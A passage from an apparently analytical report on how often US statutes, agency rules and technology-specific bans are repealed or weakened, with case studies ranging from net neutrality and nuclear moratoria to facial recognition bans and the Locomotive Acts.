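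| 2,059 federal programmes, 1971–2003 (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Termination | About 1% a year in the first ten years; 15% within 20 years |
| The same programmes | Termination or restructuring | 4% to 5% a year in the first ten years |
| 175 agencies, 1923–1973 (Kaufman) | Absence in 1973 | 15% in 50 years |
| Agencies created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | Termination | 62% by the end of the study |
| Major federal statutes, 1877–2012 (Ragusa and Birkhead) | Major repeals | 89, or 1.3 per Congress |
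| Significant federal laws (Maltzman and Shipan) | First amendment, in either direction | Sooner for laws written by diverse coalitions |
| More than 800 close state referendums since 1900 (Freitas-Groff) | Whether the policy, or a version of it, was in force at a later date | Just under 80% of narrow winners in force after 100 years |

The largest differences come from what each study counted. Freitas-Groff treated a policy as in force if some version of it was, so a law still counted as surviving if it had been diluted, or repealed and later restored. Berry, Burden and Howell would have recorded some such changes as restructurings. Their rate for termination alone is the fairer comparison, but the results still differ. At a termination rate of 1% a year, only 37% of programmes would last a century.

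Part of that gap is due to the kind of law. Congress can end a spending programme by not funding it, while a rule that bans or requires something usually stays in force until somebody acts against it. Programmes also compete for a limited budget, which gives legislators a reason to cut some. A safety rule with no large budget resembles the referendum policies in this respect, but if it depends on a funded agency to inspect and prosecute, it shares some of a programme's vulnerability.

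The remaining difference is due to age. Berry, Burden and Howell measured their 1% annual rate in programmes' first decade, when the risk is high, so extending it to a century probably exaggerates the losses. A 20% loss over 100 years averages about 0.2% a year, but that includes many later decades with few losses. For a new statute, the first-decade figures for programmes are the safer starting point, even though programmes and safety rules differ.

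### Attention and room to bargain

Freitas-Groff favors the explanation that policies persist because people stop thinking about them. A proposal usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is higher than normal. Interest then returns to normal, and few people have the time or money to reopen the question. The same happens after a proposal fails, which would explain why so many that narrowly lose never become law. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that policies built up their own support.

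This differs from Ragusa's explanation, in which beneficiaries organise to defend a law. If an old law suddenly returns to the news, it loses any protection that came from inattention, but organised beneficiaries could still save it. The Affordable Care Act fits Ragusa's account better, because it survived in 2017, when attention to its repeal was at its highest. But one famous health law is weak evidence about hundreds of lesser-known policies, and both processes may be at work.

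The referendum data give some evidence that attention matters. Policies that received more news coverage before the election season, or that directly affected more people, were somewhat less likely to persist. Importance by itself made no clear difference, whether Freitas-Groff judged it by his own five-point rating or by official forecasts of a measure's cost to the state, so trivial laws that nobody bothered to repeal don't fully explain the high average persistence. A law on a subject that is still gaining public attention, such as AI, is probably somewhat less likely to persist than the average referendum policy.

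Freitas-Groff also found signs of less persistence where legislators could bargain over the size of a policy. Failed tax measures and failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. These later versions narrow the gap between proposals that initially passed and those that initially failed, but they do not show that negotiable laws are more likely to be repealed.

The same flexibility can plausibly lead legislators to weaken a law after it passes. They can raise the size threshold in a technology law, lower its fines or move its start date. Colorado's legislators moved the start date of the state's AI Act in 2025. These changes are easier to agree on than repeal because they leave room for the bargaining that Ragusa says a straight repeal lacks.

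### Do repeals remove bad laws?

Ragusa and Birkhead devote a chapter of *Congress in Reverse* (2020) to repeal as problem-solving, and reject the view that legislatures mostly repeal laws that have failed. Ragusa regards politicians' talk of fixing bad laws as "cheap talk" that hides partisan motives. Their data support him to a degree, because repeal depends heavily on the majority party's unity, while a law's defects are the same whether the majority is united or divided. If legislatures did mostly repeal failed laws, a high rate of repeal would be reassuring, and a well-designed law would be at less risk.

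But party strength could determine when legislatures repeal laws even if the laws' faults determine which ones they repeal. A united majority that wants to repeal many laws may start with the ones that have worked worst. Defects are also much harder to measure than votes, and a poor measure would make them look unimportant even if they mattered.

The sample may also bias the result. Ragusa and Birkhead found their cases largely through newspapers and histories, which cover party fights more than bipartisan corrections. The repeal of the Affordable Care Act's tax-form provision was one such correction. Democrats had passed the provision, but many of them came to see it as a burden on small businesses, and the Senate voted 87 to 12 to remove it.

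Some of the most famous repeals were not simple party contests either. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure passed by Congress. Only the drive against Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol, succeeded. Party played no apparent role when Congress approved the ban, and the deepest division was between cities and the countryside. Opponents had warned from the start that the government could not enforce it. The Democrats took up repeal in their 1932 platform, and the ban ended in 1933, 14 years after the states ratified it.

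The repeal drives that failed were more closely tied to party programmes. In their party platforms, Democrats called nine times between 1948 and 1980 for the repeal of all or part of the Taft–Hartley Act, a 1947 law restricting trade unions. The clause they most wanted to remove is still in force. Republicans called for the repeal of the Affordable Care Act in their 2012 and 2016 platforms.

Congress has also reversed its own recent legislation without a change of party control. In 1988 it expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover very high medical bills, and charged better-off beneficiaries a new tax to pay for it. Many of them protested, and in 1989 Congress repealed most of the law. Democrats held the majority in both chambers both times.

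## How often are agency regulations withdrawn or struck down?

Congress has overturned well under 0.1% of the rules agencies have issued since 1996. Courts reject roughly 9% of the most important regulations in whole or in part, and agencies revise most of their own rules at some point. A regulation can last for decades, as the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land did. A contested rule that an agency finishes shortly before the presidency changes party is much more likely to be reversed.

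### How agencies make and repeal rules

A US agency usually makes a regulation in five steps:

1. Its staff gather evidence and draft a proposal, using powers that a statute gives the agency. This stage took four years on average for one group of limits on toxic air pollution, according to Wagner, West and colleagues, in *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017).
2. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft.
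3. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments.
4. It answers the significant comments and publishes a final rule with its reasons.
5. It sends the rule to Congress, which can vote to disapprove it. People whom the rule affects can also challenge it in court.

Agencies can skip the public proposal if they have "good cause", such as an emergency or a trivial correction. Between 2003 and 2010, they issued about 35% of major rules without a proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. Major rules are broadly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.

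An agency repealing a rule has to repeat these steps and address the evidence behind the old rule, as the Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration dropped the order in 1981, arguing that most carmakers would choose automatic belts that people could detach. The Court ruled against the repeal. The department had concluded that airbags saved lives at a reasonable cost, so it had to consider requiring only airbags before it dropped the whole requirement.

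Agencies can still repeal rules after *State Farm*. The Court later held that an agency need not prove its new policy is better than the old one (Davis Noll 2021, *Tired of Winning*). But many rules are issued with official estimates that their benefits exceed their costs. An agency repealing such a rule has to explain why the country should give up those benefits, and gathering new evidence can take years. Export controls are exempt from most of these steps, so the Commerce Department could announce in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI chip export rule it had issued that January.

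Courts can strike down a rule because the agency skipped a required step, reasoned badly or exceeded its powers. In June 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision changed how judges decide whether an agency has exceeded its powers. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Successive administrations could therefore read the same phrase differently and both win in court. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to find the best reading themselves. This makes it riskier for agencies to base new rules on old, vague statutes. It also means that courts no longer defer to an agency when it repeals a rule based on a new reading of the law.

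Nobody yet knows how much difference the decision will make. Davis Noll cites research on federal appeals courts in which agencies won 77% of cases decided under *Chevron* and 56% under a weaker form of deference. The gap probably overstates the effect of deference, because judges may have chosen the standard that fit the outcome they wanted. In a separate study of the Supreme Court, agencies won 76% of cases with *Chevron* deference and 66% with none. *Deference Realities* (2026), which compares periods going back to 1875, leaves open the possibility that the law on deference doesn't affect whether agencies win.

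### How often Congress overturns rules

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Under the Congressional Review Act, a resolution to overturn a new regulation needs only a simple majority if the Senate votes within 60 of its working days. If Congress adjourns before this period ends, the 60 days restart in the next session. An incoming Congress can therefore review rules from roughly the last five months of the previous administration. For the Congress that arrived in 2025, this "lookback" period began on 16 August 2024.

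Presidents seldom want to overturn their own agencies' rules, so almost all the successful resolutions have followed a change of party in the White House.

| Year | Actions overturned | President who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush |
| 2017 | 15 | Donald Trump |
| 2018 | 1 | Donald Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Joe Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Donald Trump |
| 2026 | At least 1 | Donald Trump |

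Congress overturned no rules in the other years. Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions enacted by the end of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). The 2026 entry is a resolution against a Bureau of Land Management rule. The resolution became law in April, according to LegiList, a bill-tracking website. A change of party does not always lead to repeals. Democrats took over the White House in 2009 with majorities in both chambers and overturned no rules.

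Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* reports that agencies issued more than 109,000 federal rules from 1996 to March 2025. The 42 rules overturned under the act are equal to about 0.04% of that total, or one in 2,600. But many of the 109,000 rules were routine, and most never faced a hostile Congress during the review period.

*The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) provides a better denominator. The Biden administration issued more than 100 major rules during the 2024 lookback period without a court forcing it to act, and Congress overturned two of them, less than 2%. Richard Revesz, one of the article's authors, ran OIRA at the time and credits the office's management of timing for the low number. He has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because the administration had finished its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles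 and power plants earlier in 2024, before the period opened. The 2% rate therefore mostly reflects rules that officials considered safe enough to issue late, and a controversial rule issued at the same time would have faced a higher risk of being overturned.

Officials had less control over the timing of five of the rules repealed in 2025. Advocacy groups had sued to make the agencies act, and courts had set deadlines that fell within the lookback period. Congress's repeal of these rules also bars the agencies from issuing similar ones.

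Nine of the 22 actions overturned in 2025 did not reach Congress in the usual way. Three were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle-emissions standards. Congress overturned them although the GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that they were not rules under the act. The other six were land-management plans that agencies had never submitted to Congress. Republicans asked the GAO whether the plans counted as rules, and the GAO concluded that they did, which started the review period. The oldest plan dated from April 2022 (Jones and Revesz, 2026, *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*).

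This approach makes older waivers, plans and similar decisions less secure, because a new administration can submit them to Congress years later. It does not reopen the review period for regulations that agencies submitted on time. Brugger reported in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (February 2026) that the effort to expand the act's reach showed no sign of slowing.

### How rules and repeals fare in court

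*Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts* (Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto) starts with all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to the end of Trump's first term. Many other studies of how agencies do in court start with published opinions, so they leave out rules that nobody challenged. Opponents challenged 397 of the 1,870 rules (21%), and judges issued opinions on 320. Of those 320, 49% survived intact, so about 163 rules, or 9% of all major rules, lost at least in part.

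The risk to a rule in court varies greatly by agency. Opponents challenged 76% of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) major rules. Of the rules that reached a ruling, only 36% of the EPA's survived intact, compared with almost three-quarters of the Federal Communications Commission's. Many of the EPA's losses were partial, and its success rate rises to 62% if wins include mixed rulings that left the rule in force while the agency fixed it. Challenges have also become more common, rising from 17% of major rules under Clinton to 28% under Trump.

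The first Trump administration did especially badly when it tried to remove rules. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a New York University think tank that also files briefs in regulatory cases, tracked the outcomes. Its litigation director, Davis Noll, analysed 278 cases that had ended in a ruling or with the agency backing down by January 2021. The administration won 65 of them, or 23%. It won 13 of the 79 cases about deregulation, a failure rate of 84%. The institute's public tracker, which groups parallel lawsuits over the same action, recorded 58 successes and 200 failures for regulatory and deregulatory actions together, according to Brookings' *Examining some of Trump's deregulation efforts*.

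Agencies most often lost because they had gone beyond their powers, but they also lost for skipping the comment process or ignoring the benefits they would be giving up. The Energy Department delayed efficiency standards for ceiling fans in March 2017 and abandoned the delay in May, after opponents sued. In 2019 a judge threw out a State Department decision that would have let people publish design files for 3D-printed guns online. Judges Trump had appointed also ruled against agencies in some cases. The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) reported that a panel of three such judges unanimously rejected a policy suspending higher penalties for carmakers that missed fuel-efficiency standards.

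The 84% failure rate covers only challenged actions that ended in a decision on the law or a withdrawal. It leaves out uncontested deregulation, lawsuits that judges dismissed on other grounds, and repeals by Congress. American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, noted that relatively few of the 110 actions that courts blocked had an estimated economic impact. Davis Noll compares the administration's record with a win rate of about 70% in earlier studies, but those studies covered many less important agency decisions. Judging by Dimenstein and colleagues' figure of 49%, the usual win rate for important rules is probably lower, though still far above the administration's 16%.

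When a court rejects a repeal, the old rule usually comes back into force, but the agency can try again. The first Trump administration appealed only 38% of its lower-court losses, and the Biden administration later dropped many of the remaining cases. A second Trump term immediately after the first would have given agencies more time to try again, so some of the old rules probably survived because of the 2020 election as well as the courts.

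The record since 2025 is harder to interpret. Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025) reports that the Trump administration lost 26 of 27 district court rulings in May 2025, after losing two-thirds to three-quarters of earlier ones. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) found that, over roughly the following year, the Supreme Court sided with Trump in more than 75% of the administration's cases that reached it as emergency requests. Both figures cover every kind of policy, including immigration, and many of the rulings were temporary. The government also chooses which of its losses to take to the Supreme Court. Neither figure can therefore replace the first-term count of deregulatory actions.

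Legal Planet also describes a more ambitious strategy in the second term, partly intended to dismantle regulation permanently. An agency can defend a repeal by arguing that the evidence for the rule was weak, or that the statute never allowed the rule. A later administration can answer the argument about weak evidence with better evidence. But if a court agrees that the best reading of the statute doesn't allow the rule, *Loper Bright* makes it much harder for a later agency to restore it.

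### How often agencies revise their rules

Wagner and colleagues traced 183 regulations in four programmes covering workplace safety, radio and television broadcasting, chemical testing, and toxic air pollution, using records that began in the mid-1970s. Agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once and had published 462 revisions, about 2.5 per rule. The share of rules revised ranged from just over half in workplace safety and broadcasting to 100% in chemical testing, which had 21 rules.

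The 73% covers revisions of every kind, not only those that weakened rules. Some revisions made rules stricter, and many were trivial, such as changing "of" to "or" in a table heading. In another correction, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, changed "should" to "shall", turning advice about concrete construction into a legal duty. However, 22% of OSHA's revisions suspended part of a rule and another 10% extended a deadline. Wagner and colleagues did not estimate how often agencies repealed whole rules.

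Only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency used a simplified procedure to exempt one class of solvent-cleaning machines from a permit programme. Wagner and colleagues suggest that a series of revisions can change a policy substantially even if each is too small to attract attention. Regulated companies prompted many of the revisions, through petitions or private negotiations.

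Changes of president seem to have affected revisions less than one might expect. Wagner and colleagues found no rise in OSHA's revisions in the two years after a new administration took office. A rise in 1986 probably followed the appointment of an agency head with a particular interest in toxic exposures. These findings are weak evidence about contested rules, because Wagner and colleagues counted only revisions with formal comment, and there were few of these in any year. The findings still suggest that much revision is routine maintenance that continues under either party.

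### Net neutrality, broadband privacy and the seat-belt interlock

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for priority. The Federal Communications Commission's power to impose these rules depends on how it classifies broadband. The commission has broad power over a "telecommunications service", such as a telephone network, but much less over an "information service".

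Under Obama, the Federal Communications Commission classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 and issued net neutrality rules. Under Trump, it voted in December 2017 to reverse that decision, and the rules ended the following June after three years in force. A federal appeals court upheld the 2015 rules and later most of the repeal, deferring to the agency both times. The Senate voted to overturn the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but the House did not. Public interest was strong, but the commission's majority had already decided to repeal the rules. The commission received about 22 million comments before the repeal, most of them fake.

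Under Biden, the FCC lacked a Democratic majority until September 2023 and restored the net neutrality rules only in April 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused them that July, ten days before most would have taken effect, and struck them down in January 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). Following *Loper Bright*, the judges decided for themselves that broadband was an information service. Vanderbilt Law School's *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* attributes the different result to *Loper Bright*.

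Party control explains the reversals of 2017 and 2024, but even after another change of party, a future commission would probably need a new statute or a favourable Supreme Court ruling to bring the rules back. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, so providers there remained subject to similar rules after the federal ones ended.

The broadband privacy rule ended much faster. The FCC adopted it in late 2016 in a 3–2 party-line vote. It required internet providers to get customers' express consent before using certain personal data for marketing, according to Orrick's *Congress Approves Joint Resolution to Repeal FCC's Broadband Privacy Rules* (2017). Republicans won the presidency days later and used the Congressional Review Act to repeal the rule. The House voted 215 to 205 and the Senate 50 to 48, according to Ad Law Access' *Congress Repeals FCC 2016 Privacy Order via Congressional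 Review Act* (2017). Trump signed the resolution on 3 April 2017, four months after the rule was officially published, when few of its requirements had taken effect.

If the commission had finished by the spring of 2016, the fast procedure would not have been available, and the new majority would have needed a full rulemaking, as it did for net neutrality. The privacy rule might still have been reversed, but some of the rule's duties would probably have taken effect first. The ban on similar rules also had less effect than its wording might suggest. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld a later rule on reporting data breaches, although the 2016 order had contained a similar requirement.

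The seat-belt interlock rule failed without a change in the party in power. From August 1973, the government required new cars to have either automatic protection or seat belts with an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Most carmakers chose the interlock, according to LSU Law Center's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) says the government meant the interlock to be temporary because automatic protection was running late.

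The interlock increased seat belt use in cars that had one. But only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts at the time, according to Marist Poll, so the rule forced most drivers to change a daily habit. Many wrote angrily to Congress. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Congress ended it in October 1974, 14 months after the rule took effect. Republicans held the White House and Democrats controlled Congress throughout that period.

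Net neutrality had wide public support, but its survival depended on who controlled the commission. The interlock was more vulnerable to public anger because it annoyed voters of both parties every time they started their cars, and they could easily identify the cause. Congress also barred the agency from requiring interlocks again, and the ban was still in force 30 years later, when the National Academies reviewed ways to increase seat-belt use.

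## How often have bans and limits on particular technologies been lifted?

US states have repealed 6 of the 16 moratoria they placed on new nuclear plants, and each of those six had lasted at least 26 years. States and large cities have passed nine bans on police use of facial recognition since 2019, and two of those ended within two years.

The studies of executive orders, statutes and agency rules cover technology along with every other subject. A set of only technology rules is a closer match for a new technology rule, and if the set is small enough, a researcher can check what happened to every rule in it, including the obscure ones. But a reversal rate based on a dozen or so cases is very rough.

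### State moratoria on nuclear plants

A nuclear moratorium is a state law that blocks new nuclear plants or sets conditions that are hard to meet. In *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants*, a memo for Wisconsin legislators, Lovell (2006) found that only Minnesota had a complete ban. Eleven states required a finding about the disposal of spent fuel. Some of them required only that the federal government had approved a disposal technology, while West Virginia required a disposal site that had operated for 24 months. At least nine states required approval from voters or the legislature.

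The number of moratoria depends on the definition. Lovell describes laws in 20 states, but some, such as those in Kansas, mainly limit which costs a utility can pass on to customers. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) counts 14 states. The table uses the 16 in the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). A few enactment dates could be off by about a year, which would hardly affect the rates.

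| State | Enacted | What a new plant needed | Outcome by late 2026 | Age at repeal, or now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1973 | Approved waste disposal | Repealed 2026 | 53 |
| Rhode Island | 1974 | Legislature's approval | In force | 52 |
| Vermont | 1975 | Legislature's approval | In force | 51 |
| California | 1976 | Approved waste technology | In force | 50 |
| Maine | About 1977 | Waste facility and statewide vote | In force | 49 |
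| Hawaii | 1978 | Two-thirds of both houses | In force | 48 |
| Montana | 1978 | Safety findings and statewide vote | Repealed 2021 | 43 |
| Connecticut | 1979 | Approved waste technology | Loosened 2022 and 2025 | 47 |
| Oregon | 1980 | Waste site and statewide vote | In force | 46 |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | Waste site and statewide vote | In force | 44 |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | Waste site and benefit to ratepayers | Repealed 2016 | 33 |
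| Kentucky | 1984 | Approved waste technology | Repealed 2017 | 33 |
| New York | 1986 | Banned on Long Island only | In force | 40 |
| Illinois | 1987 | Approved waste technology or legislature's approval | Loosened 2023, repealed 2026 | 39 |
| Minnesota | 1994 | Banned outright | In force | 32 |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Working waste site | Repealed 2022 | 26 |

The ten restrictions still in force match the list in *Nuclear Energy Restrictions* (2026) from DSIRE, a database of state energy policies. Sources disagree about the year of the Illinois repeal because the legislature passed it in late 2025 and it became law in January 2026. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, adds that New York conditionally lifted a wider, statewide moratorium decades ago. The table omits that moratorium.

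Six of the 16 laws (38%) have been repealed. The laws have been in force for a combined 686 years, so the hazard of repeal is 6 / 686, or 0.9% a year. If Connecticut's exemptions also count as a failure, the share rises to 44% and the hazard to 1.0%. Congress terminates young federal programmes at a similar rate, 1% a year, but this is a coincidence because the moratoria failed at a very different age.

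No state repealed a moratorium before 2016, by which time the 16 laws had been in force for a combined total of about 554 years. A forecaster in 2015 might have called them permanent. In the roughly 130 combined years since then, states have repealed six, or about 4.5% of the laws in force each year. At that rate, more than a third of the remaining laws would be gone by 2036.

The laws probably lasted so long because few companies wanted to build the reactors they prohibited. Nuclear projects were already running over budget or being cancelled in the late 1970s. The two reactors recently completed at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, which had no moratorium, were the first newly built in the country in more than 30 years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. For most of that time, the moratoria therefore blocked few projects, and nobody had much reason to campaign against them.

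That changed when demand for electricity began to rise and states set targets for cutting carbon emissions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives these as reasons for the recent repeals, along with the hope of attracting new kinds of reactor. The trade body adds the power needs of AI data centres. The original worry about waste remains, since Congress withdrew funding for the planned national repository at Yucca Mountain in 2011 and there is still no permanent site. New Jersey's old law required a disposal method approved by federal regulators, and none existed. The state dealt with this by accepting safe storage that complies with federal rules instead, as World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* explains.

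Repeal is still difficult even when the politics favour it. Seven of the 12 states that had nuclear restrictions in 2025 considered loosening them that year, but only Connecticut did so (Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear's *2024-25 State Activities in Nuclear Overview*, 2025). In May 2026 Minnesota's legislature funded a study of new plants but kept its ban (American Nuclear Society's *State news*). Massachusetts lawmakers were still considering a repeal at the end of November (Healy's *Power moves and penny pinches*, 2026). Meanwhile, a New York senator plans to propose a new two-year moratorium (Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*).

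Four of the moratoria came from ballot measures, in Hawaii and Montana in 1978, Oregon in 1980 and Massachusetts in 1982 (Ballotpedia, *Nuclear energy ballot measures*). Only Montana's has been lifted. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies approved by voters tend to stay in force, but four cases would also fit many other explanations.

### Bans on police use of facial recognition

Police use facial recognition software to identify suspects by comparing a photograph of a face with a database of known people. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments from using it, and about 20 cities and counties followed by the end of 2021. Many were small towns in Massachusetts and California, where a later change to the ban might go unnoticed outside the town.

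The table therefore includes only states, and cities of more than 350,000 people, that passed a binding law against police use in general. It tracks them to the end of 2024.

| Place | Passed | Outcome by the end of 2024 | Years before a cut, or observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | In force, with a technical fix | 5.6 |
| Oakland | July 2019 | In force | 5.5 |
| Boston | June 2020 | In force | 4.5 |
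| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | In force | 4.3 |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Narrowed 2021 | 0.6 |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | Lifted for violent crime, July 2022 | 1.6 |
| Minneapolis | February 2021 | In force | 3.9 |
| Virginia | April 2021 | Replaced by conditions on use, July 2022 | 1.2 |
| Maine | Mid-2021 | In force | 3.5 |

Three of the nine bans (33%) were lifted or narrowed over about 31 years of combined exposure, a rate of about 10% a year. Vermont only added an exception for investigating the sexual exploitation of children. If that change isn't counted, the figures fall to two of nine and about 6% a year.

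These results depend heavily on small choices of definition. San Francisco's original wording accidentally made it illegal for the city to issue phones that unlock by scanning the owner's face, and supervisors corrected this in December 2019. Counting that correction as a narrowing would raise the hazard to about 16%. The table also excludes a California ban that covered only police body cameras and a Baltimore ban that exempted the police, both temporary measures that lapsed around the end of 2022. If they were included and their expiry counted as failure, five of the 11 measures would have failed.

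Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year after the ban took effect, the legislature authorised its use and set a minimum accuracy score for the software. In New Orleans, murders had risen sharply and the police department was short of officers. The mayor asked the council to relax the city's ban, and it agreed by four votes to two. In both places the police had wanted the tool from the start and kept asking for it, whereas for decades nobody pushed as persistently against the nuclear moratoria.

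Maine's law may have lasted partly because it gave the police less reason to object. It bans most government use of facial recognition but lets officers request a search when they are investigating a serious crime and have good evidence against the person. New Orleans and Virginia started with stricter rules and later adopted ones broadly similar to Maine's.

### What such small sets can support

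Both counts include every rule that fits their definitions, so there is little doubt about what happened to these 25 rules. It is uncertain what would happen to the next rule of the same kind. A 95% range covers the annual risks of failure that could plausibly have produced the observed number of failures, assuming every rule faced the same independent risk each year.

| Set and definition of failure | Failed | Share (95% range) | Yearly hazard (95% range) |
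|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear moratoria, repeal | 6 of 16 | 38% (15%–65%) | 0.9% (0.3%–1.9%) |
| Nuclear moratoria, repeal or loosening | 7 of 16 | 44% (20%–70%) | 1.0% (0.4%–2.1%) |
| Facial recognition bans, lifted | 2 of 9 | 22% (3%–60%) | 6% (0.7%–21%) |
| Facial recognition bans, lifted or narrowed | 3 of 9 | 33% (7%–70%) | 10% (2%–29%) |

The central estimate is that a facial recognition ban has a 10% chance of being reversed each year, but the data do not rule out 2% or 29%. At 2% a year, 82% of bans would still be intact after ten years, compared with 3% at 29% a year. One more reversal would have raised the central estimate to 13%.

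The true ranges are even wider, because the cases are not independent. States copy each other's laws and respond to the same electricity prices, and the cities that banned facial recognition mostly had Democratic governments and acted within two years of each other. Six repeals driven by one national change in energy policy are weaker evidence than six unrelated repeals.

Even so, the difference between nuclear moratoriums and facial recognition bans is probably real. No nuclear moratorium was repealed in its first 25 years. Together those periods add up to 400 years, and a record that long without a repeal would be unlikely if the yearly chance of repeal were much above 0.9%. For facial recognition bans, the yearly chance of reversal is at least 2% on the broader definition. The comparison is slightly unfair because that definition counts narrowing as well as repeal, but no moratorium was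 loosened in its first 25 years either, apart from the older New York law that the table omits.

Pooling the two sets would give nine failures in 717 years, or 1.3% a year, but that rate would describe neither set. The better guide for a new rule is the set it more closely resembles. If an organised group already wants to do what the rule forbids, the facial recognition bans are the closer match, despite the smaller sample.

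### The Locomotive Acts, 1865–1896

Britain wrote its early limits on road vehicles for steam engines that weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. An 1861 act let them travel at up to 10 miles an hour in open country. The Locomotives Act of 1865 cut this to 4 miles an hour, and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag.

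Parliament relaxed the rules in stages. In 1878 it dropped the national requirement for the flag and let the person on foot walk 20 yards ahead instead of 60. The rest of the law still applied when petrol cars arrived from Germany and France, so a light car that could go as fast as a galloping horse legally had to follow a pedestrian.

Car owners such as the engineer Sir David Salomons campaigned to change the law in 1895, joined by promoters who hoped to make money from the new industry. A Liberal government introduced a bill that year but lost power before passing it. The Conservatives passed a similar one in 1896. It freed vehicles under three tons from the crew and walking requirements and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour, which officials then reduced to 12. Heavy steam engines remained under the stricter rules.

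The technology had changed, and there were now owners and investors with a reason to lobby. Nobody had shown that fast vehicles were harmless. In August 1896, within days of the act's approval, a car giving demonstration rides in London hit and killed Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian known to have died that way in Britain. The act still took effect in November as planned.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines, from 1976

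Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. When this became practical in the early 1970s, some of the scientists involved feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and cause disease. In 1974 they called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and in 1975 they agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar, California.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as releasing modified organisms into the environment, and sorted the rest by risk into four levels of physical containment. The lowest level required ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest required sealed facilities like those used for the most dangerous pathogens. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside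 a laboratory.

Evidence soon suggested that the original fear was exaggerated. A 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not readily turn the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into a cause of epidemics. NIH scientists then tested a bad case by putting the genes of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into the bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, and in most of the tests no mice were infected.

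NIH's revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, two and a half years after the originals. They exempted some experiments and lowered the containment level for many others. By 1982 most work needed few special precautions, but an agency advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. NIH was still amending them in 2024.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which evidence reduced the fear, although interests also played a part. Researchers wanted to get on with their work, and companies were starting to use the technique to make medicines such as insulin. The historian Susan Wright has argued that these pressures led officials to read the Falmouth findings too broadly, since the workshop had concentrated on epidemics caused by one weakened strain. Her criticism is fair about the speed of the first relaxation, but harder to sustain for the later ones, because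 by then thousands of laboratories had used the technique without any known outbreak.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land, from 1973

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months to find out whether people would get used to the booms. By the end, about a quarter of residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

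The ban then had few powerful opponents in the United States and, like the nuclear moratoria, imposed little burden. With the American project cancelled, the only Western supersonic airliner was the British and French Concorde, which flew mainly across the Atlantic from 1976 until it retired in 2003. For about two decades after that, no airline had a supersonic aircraft.

New designs have since weakened the case for a ban based on speed alone. When an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, its shock wave can bend upward in the warmer air below and never reach the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a test aircraft in early 2025. NASA built the X-59, whose long, thin shape is meant to turn the boom into a quiet thump.

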